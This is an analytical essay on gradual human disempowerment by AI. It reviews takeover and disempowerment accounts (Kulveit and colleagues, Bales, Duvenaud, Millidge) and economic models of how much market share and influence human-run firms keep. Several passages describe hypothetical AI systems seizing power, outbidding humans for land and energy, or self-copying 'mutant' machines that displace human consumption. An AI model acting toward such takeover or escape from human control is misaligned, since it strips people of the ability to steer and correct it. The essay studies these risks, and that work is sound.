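# Human survival in niches and human influence in accounts of AI-driven disempowerment

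## Surviving, living well and having influence

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesised process in which humanity loses control of its economies, cultures and governments bit by bit, as AI systems take over work and decisions that people used to handle. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length, and by October 2026 CBS News had brought it to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. In the harshest accounts, humans die out. In milder ones, there may still be firms whose customers want something a person made, or communities that run their own affairs. The people in those firms and communities could thrive and still have no say over the rest of the world.

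In an invented example, twelve people work in a furniture workshop and choose the designs, the timber and the new hires themselves. The workshop is a human-run organisation, meaning that humans make its consequential decisions rather than just owning it or approving what software proposes. It sells €2 million of furniture a year. Human-run furniture makers across the country sell €1 billion in total, which is 0.1% of a €1 trillion economy. Over the next thirty years the economy grows a hundredfold (about 17% a year). Nearly all of that growth comes from AI-run firms, meaning firms whose consequential decisions are made by AI systems, regardless of who owns the shares. Enough buyers still want furniture made by people that sales and pay triple in real terms, both at the workshop and across human-run furniture makers as a whole. Even so, these makers' share of the economy falls to 0.003%.

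The workshop has found a niche, a part of the market where human-run organisations survive even though AI competitors are cheaper or faster elsewhere. Its staff are three times as rich as their predecessors, but their trade's share of the economy is about a thirtieth of what it was. If the AI-run firms wanted to use the local forest for something other than timber, a dozen cabinetmakers could not stop them, even with a full order book.

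### Why people have counted so far

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, with plenty of exceptions, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing where to work. They also do so without intending to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second mechanism matters more and is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

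In their example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all work for pay, and the buyer earns money by doing useful work too. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI systems do the work instead, most people will by default stop receiving wages, and that will remove most of what steers production towards things people want.

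The same reasoning applies to states. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income. Their governments can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Culture has depended on people in a more basic way, since an ideology that destroyed its believers lost its only means of spreading. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without believers.

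Competition removes the need for humans. A firm that insists on close human oversight moves more slowly than a rival that hands its decisions over to AI. Training a human expert takes years, while a copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it, and employers pay no social contributions on it. People who expect a job to disappear stop training for it, so it disappears sooner. States face similar pressure from rival states. It is also hard for one social system to make up for failures in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them.

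This argument relies on mechanisms and historical parallels, with no formal model or estimate. The rentier states are probably its best evidence, but it seems weakest on ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, grants that human wages disappear but considers who receives the money instead. If AI systems earn nothing, all income is capital income and goes to the humans who own the capital. If they do earn wages, competition among cheaply copied AIs may push those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax them at more than half. A small number of people would then have enormous power and the rest very little. On this view, that concentration of human power is bad, but it leaves humanity as a whole in charge.

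David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, took up the ownership point in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He pictures a small remnant of humans who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's but neither produce anything in it nor decide what it does. He does not see why anyone would keep honouring their ownership. He also concedes that he has no conclusive account of how humans would fail to keep some small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

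### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay as wealthy as before or become wealthier, but their share of influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich.

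The cabinetmakers are an example of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in this condition the usual economic statistics would look excellent, with rapid growth and new technology, while more and more of the activity served ends unrelated to people. Elections would continue and politicians would formally decide, but they would ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law means. Human cultural work might flourish as never before and still end up on the margins, a pattern they illustrate with Indigenous peoples in North America today. Human creators "might persist but find themselves increasingly relegated to niche markets", or else give high-level direction to AI systems that do the creating. Kulveit and colleagues therefore already allow for niches, as one form of relative disempowerment, and they say the cultural version is not obviously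 bad in itself. They worry that people would be much less able to steer what came next.

One degree can turn into the other. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become more expensive even as most goods get cheaper. Suppose the workshop starts out paying €50,000 a year in rent, or 2.5% of its sales. If land is so scarce that rents grow as fast as the whole economy, then after thirty years the rent is €5 million, out of sales of €6 million, and the workshop closes. If rents rise only tenfold, the rent is €500,000, about 8% of sales, and the workshop can afford it. Demand for handmade tables is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how hard the rest of the economy competes for land.

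In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud expects the first phase to look very good for the average person, with services and most goods getting cheaper, and he thinks it might last a long time. He expects the frightening phase to come later, once the machine economy has doubled enough times that some basic resource, perhaps land or power, runs short again. If so, people's comfort in the first phase is weak evidence that they will be comfortable later.

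### Three ways to lose power

Relative and absolute disempowerment differ in degree. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) instead distinguishes kinds of disempowerment, starting from the different things philosophers mean by power.

Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. It can be harmless, as when an honourable basketball coach has power over players who consent to it because it serves them. When such power is illegitimate, Bales calls the result domination. Power *to* do things is capacity, and Bales cares most about the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, social ties and some meaning. Losing that capacity is incapacitation. Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

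Humanity can survive and live well while having little influence. Bales describes a case in which humanity keeps control of most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody on Earth is incapacitated, but humanity is almost totally disenfranchised because it has no say in nearly everything that civilisation does. The Earth has become an enclave, a community that governs its own affairs inside a larger order it does not control.

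The workshop is the same case on a small scale. If all the surviving human-run organisations are like it, pleasant to work in and irrelevant to what the AI-run firms do, then the niche has completely prevented incapacitation but has not reduced disenfranchisement at all. It is harder to say whether the cabinetmakers are dominated. No one orders them about, but suppose an AI-run landlord could evict them and merely has no reason to. Some philosophers would count this as domination, because they think the ability to interfere is enough. Bales notes this view but mostly sets it aside to concentrate on power that someone actually exercises. For people in niches, unexercised power may matter more.

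Bales offers two reasons why AI systems might leave the Earth alone. The systems might have some minimal concern for human flourishing, or humans might have weapons destructive enough, and safe enough from a first strike, that seizing the planet would not be worth the retaliation. In the second case humans have leverage, meaning they can harm the other side or withhold something it needs. The human enclave looks the same from the inside in both cases, but only the second makes its survival depend on something its inhabitants control.

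Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems seize power, and doubts that existing arguments show it is likely. The three senses work just as well for a slow handover that nobody planned. One gap is that Bales's definition does not count humanity as disenfranchised when a single human dictator steers the world, because a human still steers it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts something close to this, so it matters which humans have influence as well as how much influence humans have.

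### Four questions to ask of any case

Put together, these distinctions yield four questions that apply to any group of humans in an AI-run economy.

1. **Do they persist?** Are the human-run firms, the workers or the communities still there, and in what numbers?
2. **How well do they live?** This concerns absolute terms: income, health, security, the capacity Bales has in mind under incapacitation.
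3. **What share of resources and decisions do they hold?** The share of resources is the fraction of all income, wealth or physical inputs that humans command. The share of decisions is the fraction of consequential choices that humans make and could have made differently.
4. **Can they reverse the arrangement?** Could they take back resources or authority after giving them up?

The second half of the third question is the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and an AI share of GDP counted separately from both labour and capital. The words "could have made differently" are meant to exclude cases such as a politician who signs whatever an AI system drafts. Humans have retained influence if they hold a large enough share to change what the wider economy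 or society does. There is no fixed percentage threshold, since a small group in the right position can obstruct a much bigger one.

The fourth question comes from the difference between delegating something and losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path that begins when people transfer consequential authority to AI systems, continues as human agency declines, and ends in permanent disempowerment once people have no realistic way to restore that agency. In this account, people could be permanently disempowered and still survive and prosper materially. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and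 *reset* goals, which can be lost through many small delegations that each made sense at the time. For example, a town that lets an AI system run its waterworks gives up little while its own engineers can still take over. If, twenty years later, those engineers have retired and nobody has trained to replace them, the town's legal right to switch back is much harder to use, even though no one repealed it.

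The four questions can have different answers for the same group. Suppose a second invented organisation, alongside the workshop, is a crew who operate the switches on a power grid that feeds a region's data centres. Over thirty years the crew has shrunk from 400 people to 40, and their pay has fallen by a third. They barely persist, they live worse than the cabinetmakers, and their combined income is negligible. But they can cut the power, so the AI-run firms in the region have to take their wishes into account. Ranking the two groups by surviving numbers and wages would put the workshop first, although only the crew has this kind of influence. The crew would lose that influence if a single automation project succeeded in replacing them.

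### Is a smaller share a loss in itself?

Suppose the cabinetmakers stay comfortable for good. Have they, or has humanity, lost anything that matters?

Kulveit and colleagues would count humanity's loss of influence as an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends of its own choosing. The LessWrong post *permanent disempowerment is the baseline* argues that the current course of AI development will probably leave humanity living well on a tiny, permanently capped share of the universe's resources. It says superintelligent AIs with even slight goodwill could keep humanity flourishing with a trivial share of their resources, and would have no reason to do it badly. In the comments, the author puts extinction at 20% and a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the cosmos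 at perhaps 2%. The author considers the cap itself the harm, because matter and energy are the only things that stay scarce for a superintelligence, and so the only things it would be a real sacrifice to give back.

Beren Millidge disagrees in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), arguing that the median person is already almost totally disempowered. If they left their job, someone nearly identical would take it. Their vote almost never decides anything, and no one asked them whether they wanted smartphones. Yet such people are reasonably happy. They find meaning in family, work and hobbies, and hardly any of them want to control the future of the universe. Millidge asks why it should matter to them whether the distant officials and bankers who shape their lives are human. Millidge also points out that descendants of aristocrats live better now than their powerful ancestors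 did. Even a tiny share of the universe would be vast, since the observable universe has somewhere between 200 billion and a trillion galaxies, and a billionth of its stars would be enough to fill hundreds of them.

Millidge's description of individual life is hard to dispute, but it does not fully answer an argument about collective power. Voters together can remove a government even though a single vote is negligible, and an employer who can replace any one worker cannot replace all of them. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the median person lives tolerably because firms and states need large numbers of such people. The contentment of individuals who lack power today therefore tells us little about how they would fare once that collective need had gone. People who do well even though nobody needs them economically would be better evidence, and Millidge offers some. Rich societies spend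 up to about 30% of GDP on welfare, and today's poor live far better than the poor of the 18th century, on what amounts to the charity of a richer society. This gives Millidge's view some support, but welfare recipients are voters and relatives of the people who pay for it, and AI systems would have neither tie to humans.

Millidge also says that the good outcome depends on AI systems continuing to respect existing property rights, at least at first, and on competition among them leaving some slack. Millidge accepts that intense competition will slowly take away whatever humans have. If a single AI system ends up with everything and is not aligned with humanity, the human share could be zero.

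The two camps draw opposite conclusions from humans' shrinking share of the economy. Millidge thinks it protects people, since there is less and less reason to rob them. Duvenaud, in the interview with Wiblin, imagines a family on one acre whom others in the economy come to regard as criminally decadent, because the same land and sunlight could run millions of virtual minds. Both calculations can be correct, because the cost of keeping humans can fall as a fraction of the total while the price others would pay for the family's acre rises. Which effect decides the family's fate probably depends on whether AI systems decide together whether to support the family or compete with one another for its land.

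Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that the small share was safe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether handing decisions to aligned AI is bad at all, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and better decision-makers might get people more of what they want. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and lists the objection that the outcome might be as good as the alternatives, or nearly so. Wiblin put a related point to Duvenaud: if some things are valuable whatever humans think of them, machines might bring them about without human permission. Duvenaud answered that humans should keep control and then choose that future, if it really is better. Bales leaves open whether a flourishing but sidelined humanity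 counts as disempowered, because the choice of word depends on how bad one thinks the situation is. Bales also says that once AI systems with moral standing exist in great numbers, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it does not follow that people deciding today whether to create them should want that.

Duvenaud's answer is in effect an argument for reversibility, and it has some appeal for both sides. If humans can still take authority back, people who think little is lost by a small share give up nothing in principle, and people who think a great deal is lost have a remedy. In practice, keeping that option open may be hard, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that rules to limit AI influence will often sacrifice economic value, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them will be. A country that keeps its engineers trained and its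 officials involved in decisions may grow more slowly than one that does not.

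## Human-run firms in a market where buyers' tastes differ

The furniture workshop example assumes that enough buyers still want the workshop's tables for it to survive, although AI-run firms sell cheaper ones. Harsher accounts deny this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI systems to become cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour, at which point companies and countries that resist handing over work and decisions "will simply be outcompeted". Whether they would be outcompeted depends on how buyers respond when one kind of good costs more than another. In the simplest version of the standard economic method for working this out, human-run firms can survive almost any price difference, but often with almost none of the market.

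### Two goods and one elasticity

Suppose buyers spend all their money on two goods, one from human-run firms and one from AI-run firms. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between them. If the human-run good becomes 1% more expensive relative to the AI-run good, buyers purchase about σ% less of it relative to the AI-run good. The simplest version assumes that σ is the same at every price. *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1977) uses this assumption in a widely used model of markets. As the paper notes, the model can describe buyers who each split their spending among the varieties, or buyers who favour different varieties. The arithmetic would be the same whether the workshop's customers were a few people who buy nothing but handmade furniture or a whole population that buys one handmade piece each.

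Let H and A be the quantities of human-run and AI-run goods that buyers purchase, and let P be the human price divided by the AI price. Buyers' satisfaction is

U = (H^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The two goods enter this formula with equal taste weights, so buyers would spend the same on each if the prices were equal. A sensible buyer gets the same extra satisfaction from the last euro spent on either good, since otherwise it would pay to move a euro from one to the other. One more unit of the human-run good adds satisfaction in proportion to H^(ρ−1), and a euro buys fewer units the higher the price is. The last euros are therefore equally useful when

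H^(ρ−1) ÷ human price = A^(ρ−1) ÷ AI price.

Rearranging gives H/A = P^(−σ), which is the relation Dixit and Stiglitz derive for any two products in a group. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of human to AI spending is P × P^(−σ), or

P^(1−σ).

A higher human price thus has two opposite effects on human-run firms' income. Each item they sell brings in P times as much as the AI version, but they sell fewer items, by a factor of P^σ. If σ is above 1, the lost sales outweigh the higher price. If σ is below 1, the higher price outweighs the lost sales. The human share of spending is P^(1−σ) divided by 1 + P^(1−σ), which gives these figures:

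| σ | Human goods cost 10 times as much | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.0000000001% |

In this model human-run firms never disappear, however high their prices, because someone always finds the first few units of their good worth buying. But at the same price ratio of 1,000, they can have a thousandth of the market or nearly all of it.

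In the σ = 0.5 row, when human-run goods cost 100 times as much as AI-run goods, buyers take one for every ten AI-run goods and so spend ten times as much on the human-run ones. Spending shifted in a similar way when farming was mechanized. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so their money went to services that machines had not made cheap. Imas expects AI to have the same effect on everything it automates, moving spending to what Imas calls the relational sector, where the person providing the service is part of what the customer pays for.

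Prices account for only part of that history. Imas cites an estimate that more than three quarters of such shifts came from rising incomes, because richer people want different things. The two-good model leaves this out, since its buyers divide their budget in the same proportions whatever its size. If people want more human attention as they get richer, the human share could hold up even when σ is somewhat above 1. Imas does not claim that this would protect labour's overall share of income, which might still fall.

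A σ of 1 or less is also a strong assumption. Dixit and Stiglitz rule it out within a group of similar products because they want some products to be absent from the market. With σ at or below 1, buyers who have no human-run goods get no satisfaction from any quantity of AI-run goods. That is hard to believe of tables, since handmade and machine-made ones are probably close substitutes. It is easier to believe of human company, or of care and teaching taken together, and σ might well be below 1 between time with other people and everything else a household buys. The right σ therefore depends on how broadly one draws the categories.

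Even a 91% share of spending for human-run firms would not guarantee human influence. Farmers are less than 2% of American workers, but the other 98% need food. If AI-run firms took only 9% of spending but supplied all the electricity and grain, they would have leverage far out of proportion to their revenue.

### Winner-take-all competition as a limiting case

As σ rises, a given price difference has a larger effect on market share. Suppose human-run goods cost 10% more than AI-run goods. The human share is 48% when σ is 2, 30% when σ is 10, 0.9% when σ is 50 and less than 0.01% when σ is 100. If human-run goods were 10% cheaper, they would take more than 99.99% of the market when σ is 100.

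As the elasticity of substitution σ goes to infinity, competition becomes winner-take-all: the cheaper producer gets the whole market, however small its advantage, and the losers exit. Dixit and Stiglitz describe this as the case of perfect substitutes, where "diversity is not valued at all". Hendrycks argues verbally, without specifying an elasticity, that the laggards are outcompeted, but his prediction needs something like a very high σ to come true in a product market.

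In some markets, competition probably does favour AI-run firms over human-run ones. A factory that buys steel or accounting software cares about price and quality and has little reason to care who runs the supplier. Human-run firms that sell to other companies are therefore more exposed to this competition than those that sell to households. Hendrycks also has militaries in mind, and a state under threat is unlikely to accept a worse defence just because people planned it.

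### How strong is the taste for human-made goods?

The figures above assume equal taste weights. If buyers would instead spend k times as much on human-run goods as on AI-run goods at equal prices, the spending ratio becomes k × P^(1−σ). With σ = 2 and a price ratio of 1,000, a tenfold preference for human-run goods raises their share from 0.1% to 1%. Bringing the share back to half would take a thousandfold preference.

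The experimental evidence on k is mixed. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 participants in which people designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and consumers said how much they would pay to play them. An AI system also designed games on its own, from a single prompt and with no way to test them. In the first study, consumers would pay an average of 47 cents for a game the AI had designed and 37 cents for one a person had designed. Games by professionals from creative industries also did worse than the AI's.

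Conlon and Schwardmann then checked whether people would pay more for a game once they knew a person had designed it, and found that they would not. Across the studies, consumers who did not know the designer valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and consumers who did know valued them 6.0 cents more. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance.

Imas reports a different pattern for physical art prints. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for prints that came either as one copy or as many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to that of AI-generated ones. Imas infers that buyers believe anything involving AI could always be reproduced, whatever the seller promises.

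The two results are compatible. A game that someone plays for about a minute is close to a pure commodity, its designer is a stranger, and an AI coding agent built even the human-designed games. A unique print gives its owner something others want and cannot get, which is what Imas thinks people pay for. So people may prefer human work, but only for a small part of what they buy. Neither experiment measures σ, which would require observing the same buyers' choices as the price difference grew from a few per cent to a factor of a hundred.

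Buyers can act on a preference for human-made goods only if they can identify them. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked consumers how likely it was that a person had designed each game, the average answer was 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Where AI-run firms can pass their goods off as human-made, the two become perfect substitutes in practice, whatever buyers say they prefer. A niche for human-made digital goods would need a label that buyers trust. Barbers and nurses do not have this problem yet, because their customers see them in person.

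### Fixed costs and the number of firms

The model so far does not determine how many human-run firms there are. Dixit and Stiglitz give each firm a fixed cost, which it must pay before it sells anything, and let firms enter until the next one would make a loss. The number of human-run firms then depends on their total revenue, whatever their share of the market.

Suppose a market is worth €1 trillion a year and human-run firms make half the sales. If each of these firms has fixed costs of €1 million and keeps a fifth of its revenue after materials and other running costs, it needs €5 million of sales to break even, so there is room for 100,000 of them. Now suppose the market grows 1,000-fold in real terms while the human share falls from 50% to 0.5%, which at σ = 2 requires a price ratio of about 200. Human-run firms then sell €5 trillion a year, ten times as much as before, and there is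 room for a million of them. Whether human enterprise appears to have grown or shrunk therefore depends on whether one counts firms or measures their share of the market.

The boom depends on fixed costs not rising. If they rise tenfold, the number of firms is back at 100,000. If they rise as fast as the market, because land or electricity has become that much more expensive, only 1,000 firms are left. Higher fixed costs would hurt the whole sector in the same way that rent hurt the workshop.

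Fixed costs also mean that a niche can disappear, because demand can fall too low to cover them even though it never quite reaches zero. If the market stays at €1 trillion and σ is 5, a price ratio of 10 leaves human-run firms with €100 million, enough for 20 of them, but a ratio of 100 leaves only €10,000, which is too little to support even one.

### Whose money is it?

Human supply is what human-run firms sell, while human demand is the spending that humans control. The calculations so far treated all buyers alike. But AI-run firms and AI systems will do some of the buying, and they may have no taste for goods from human-run firms.

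Suppose humans control a fraction h of all spending and only humans buy human-run goods. If humans spend a share s of their money on these goods, as in the table, then human-run firms' share of the economy is h × s. When s is 50%, that share is 5% if h is 10% and 0.5% if h is 1%. Even in the favourable case where σ is 0.5 and s is 91%, an h of 1% leaves human-run firms with 0.9% of the economy. The fraction h may well shrink, for instance if wages disappear and AI-run firms reinvest their earnings instead of paying them out.

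Selling to AI-run firms would therefore be worth a lot, even if they spent only a small share of their money on goods from human-run firms. Suppose humans controlled 1% of all spending and used 91% of it to buy from human-run firms. If AI-run firms controlled the other 99% and spent just 1% of it on the same goods, they would bring in slightly more revenue than the human customers.

Human supply also feeds human demand, since human-run firms pay wages and profits to people who then go shopping. Assume that human-run firms pay everything they take in to humans, that AI-run firms pay a fraction d of their revenue to humans as dividends, rent or taxes that fund benefits, and that AI-run firms buy nothing from human-run ones. Human income as a fraction of the economy is then

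h = hs + d(1 − hs), which gives h = d/(1 − s + ds).

If d is 1% and humans spend half their money on human-run goods, h settles at about 2%. If they spend 91% on human-run goods, h settles at 10%, because each euro that reaches them passes through many human hands before it leaves. Buying from one another multiplies the inflow but cannot replace it. If d is zero, the only stable value of h is also zero. If people spend a tenth of their income on AI-run goods and sell nothing in return, their income shrinks by a tenth with each round of spending, to about 12% of its original level after twenty rounds. A human economy inside an AI economy is like a small country that imports more than it exports, which can go on for as long as somebody sends it money.

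### Cost gaps and growth gaps

A one-off cost gap is much less dangerous to the human share than a gap that keeps widening. If goods from AI-run firms become ten times cheaper than those from human-run firms and the gap then stops growing, the human share at σ = 2 falls to 9% and stays there. If prices instead start equal and the ratio doubles every five years, the human share at the same σ falls to 0.1% after fifty years and about 0.0001% after a hundred. With σ = 0.5, the same trend would raise the human share to 97% after fifty years, so whether σ is above or below 1 matters even more when the gap keeps growing.

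The firms themselves can also grow at different rates. If human-run and AI-run firms start with half the market each, and human-run firms grow by 2% a year and AI-run firms by 12%, human-run firms will have 0.9% of the market after fifty years. After a century they will have less than 0.01%, although they will be seven times their original size. Their share can shrink this much without anyone driving them out of the market. If growth rates are fixed, any difference between them, however small, takes the slower group's share towards zero.

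In practice, growth rates might not stay fixed, because rarity can be an advantage. As human-run goods become scarce relative to AI-run goods, buyers will pay more for each human-run item. At σ = 2, human-run goods that are a hundred times rarer than AI-run goods sell for ten times the price. Suppose human-run firms need ten times as much capital to make each item. While their price is less than ten times the AI price, they earn a lower return and grow more slowly, so their goods become rarer and the price rises. Once it reaches ten times the AI price, returns are equal and both groups grow at the same rate. The human share then stops falling, at 9%, although human-run firms still have higher costs.

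For this to work, human-run firms must be able to expand when prices are good, and the productivity gap must stop widening. Both conditions are doubtful, partly because nobody can copy a skilled worker the way they can copy an AI system. If the output of human-run firms stays constant while that of AI-run firms grows 10,000-fold, then at σ = 2 human-made goods become 100 times as expensive relative to AI-made goods, and the human share still falls from 50% to 1%. The human producers could be very well off by then, but like the cabinetmakers they would be relatively disempowered.

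Some models include no advantage from being rare, and their results are bleak as a consequence. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably distinguish them from machines that work as intended. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Prices would normally steer resources back towards what people want, but they fail here because buyers cannot tell which machines to avoid.

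### What a niche needs in order to preserve influence

In this model, human-run firms can survive as long as buyers see some difference between human-run and AI-run goods and the resulting sales cover the fixed costs of at least one firm. Keeping a substantial share of the economy requires much more. That share is h × s, so it will be small if either factor is small.

s stays high only if σ is around 1 or lower for a large part of what people buy, or if the price gap stops growing before it becomes large, since a strong taste for goods from human-run firms can make up for a moderate gap. h stays high only if humans keep receiving a good part of the income that AI-run firms generate, through ownership, taxation or sales to those firms. An account in which humans stay influential through niches has to defend both a high s and a high h, and the public's love of handmade things supports only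 a high s.

Customers who value human work usually value the person serving them, and may not care who runs the company. Imas opens with Starbucks, which tried using fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. But an AI-run chain could employ baristas too, with AI systems choosing the sites, menu, prices and staff. Imas acknowledges a version of this point, noting that a tailor or a teacher may still be selling labour to capital. Demand for human work can keep people employed without keeping any human-run firm in business, so it may have no effect on the share of decisions that humans make.

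Competition within the niche also pushes human-run firms to hand decisions to AI systems. With σ at 5, a human-run firm that is one of many small competitors and halves its price sells about 32 times as many items and takes in 16 times as much revenue. If letting an AI system make its purchasing and hiring decisions would allow it to halve its price, it has a strong incentive to do so. The more sensitive its customers are to price, the less likely the firm is to remain human-run, even if it keeps the same name.

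### Published models seldom report both survival and share

Few published economic models of AI report both whether human-run firms survive competition with AI-run firms and what share of the economy they keep. Many do not include such competition at all. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, treats AI as an input that one representative firm buys, and describes competition between AI-native firms and established human ones as its "most consequential remaining structural extension".

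The closest model is in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind. It describes an economy of fourteen people: six coders, six writers, and two coordinators who are poor at both tasks but help others work together. Firms can hire these people, run copies of an AI system, or do both. They sell in a deep market, where buyers will take any amount at a steady price, and in a niche market, where demand runs out at a fixed quantity.

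People keep their jobs in this model for a different reason than in the two-good model, because buyers do not care who made the product. Human teams survive partly because their members' skills complement one another, and partly because the niche is too small for a giant AI-run firm to benefit from its scale. Once AI systems coordinate so well that a larger firm always produces more per worker, a single AI firm supplies the deep market, but firms with only human workers can still survive in the niche.

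Imas and colleagues report employment, wages and types of firm, but they do not give the human share of the whole economy in the sections that work through this example. When AI systems surpass every human at coding and writing but coordinate no better than before, all fourteen people still have work. Specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 0.39 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 0.48, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. These figures imply that total human pay falls by about 90%. The demand curve also implies that spending in the niche cannot exceed 15 units. Spending in the deep market has no such ceiling, so when one AI firm supplies that market and humans work only in the niche, the human share of the two markets combined tends towards zero as the deep market grows.

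Human-only firms in this model can vanish abruptly. Imas and colleagues raise the wage people could get outside these markets from 0.25 to 1, then gradually improve AI systems' coordination. At first all twelve specialists have jobs. Once AI-only production becomes slightly cheaper than human-only production at that wage, the human-only firms disappear and the specialists all lose their jobs. This happens because the product is the same whoever makes it, so σ is effectively infinite, and because people will not work for less than they can get elsewhere.

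*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) treats the number of firms separately from their market shares, but its firms use AI rather than being run by it. Each firm in the model sells a slightly different product and can pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Firms that do not adopt it stay in business but lose market share. Sales become more concentrated in large firms until about 15% of firms have adopted AI, then less concentrated as smaller firms adopt it too. About 18% of American firms currently use AI. The model fixes the number of these competing firms in advance, so their survival is an assumption and only their market shares are a result.

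Other papers usually track one outcome. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether the human population survives alongside AI systems that grow at a different rate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) tracks the human share of resources and finds conditions under which it falls to or below its baseline in finite time.

Control over decisions gets less attention than money. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring it through decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. The proposed measures are how these coalitions are distributed, how few members the smallest ones need, and how many of those members are human. If AI systems held two seats on a five-seat board where three votes decide, the three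 humans could still pass anything they agreed on. If AI systems took a third seat, the human share of seats would fall only from 60% to 40%, but the two remaining humans could no longer pass or block anything by themselves.

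## Human workers when AI can do every job

Human-run firms could lose almost their whole market without people losing their jobs, because AI-run firms can hire people too. Economists have an old argument, called comparative advantage, for why these firms might keep hiring people even once AI could do every job better than any person. A worker who is worse than another at everything is still worth hiring, as long as the better worker's time is limited and has more valuable uses.

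### Why firms would hire a worse worker

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, applied the argument to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, one unit of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Suppose the same human would produce only $50 as an engineer.

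| | Appointment | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, one unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human, one hour | $200 | $50 |

One unit of computing power and one human hour produce the most, $2,200, when the AI does engineering and the human sees the patient. They produce $1,050 if the two swap jobs, and at most $2,000 if the human stays at home. So the human gets work even though the AI is five times better at medicine and forty times better at engineering.

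The example also implies a ceiling on the doctor's pay. If patients bid up the price of care until a human appointment brought in $400, an AI appointment would bring in $2,000, as much as the AI earns from engineering, so owners of computing power would start offering appointments too. The human doctor can therefore earn at most a fifth of what computing power earns in its best use. If computing power became so plentiful that another unit earned only $100, the ceiling would drop to $20.

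Smith replies that this will not happen, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. This claim about demand does not follow from comparative advantage alone. The essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that the principle shows some human labour will stay useful, but not how much it will pay, how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

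The human share of GDP could shrink even under Smith's optimistic figures. Smith imagines GDP per person reaching $10 million and rich customers happily paying $300 for a haircut. A hairdresser who gives 1,500 haircuts a year would then take in $450,000, which is a very good living by today's standards but only 4.5% of GDP per person.

### When energy is worth more to computers than to people

Comparative advantage protects workers only if the resource that limits AI is one people do not need. Chips meet this condition because people do not rely on them for food or heat, but Smith treats energy as the exception. If more energy were all it took to make more computing power, the owners of computing power might bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel or food.

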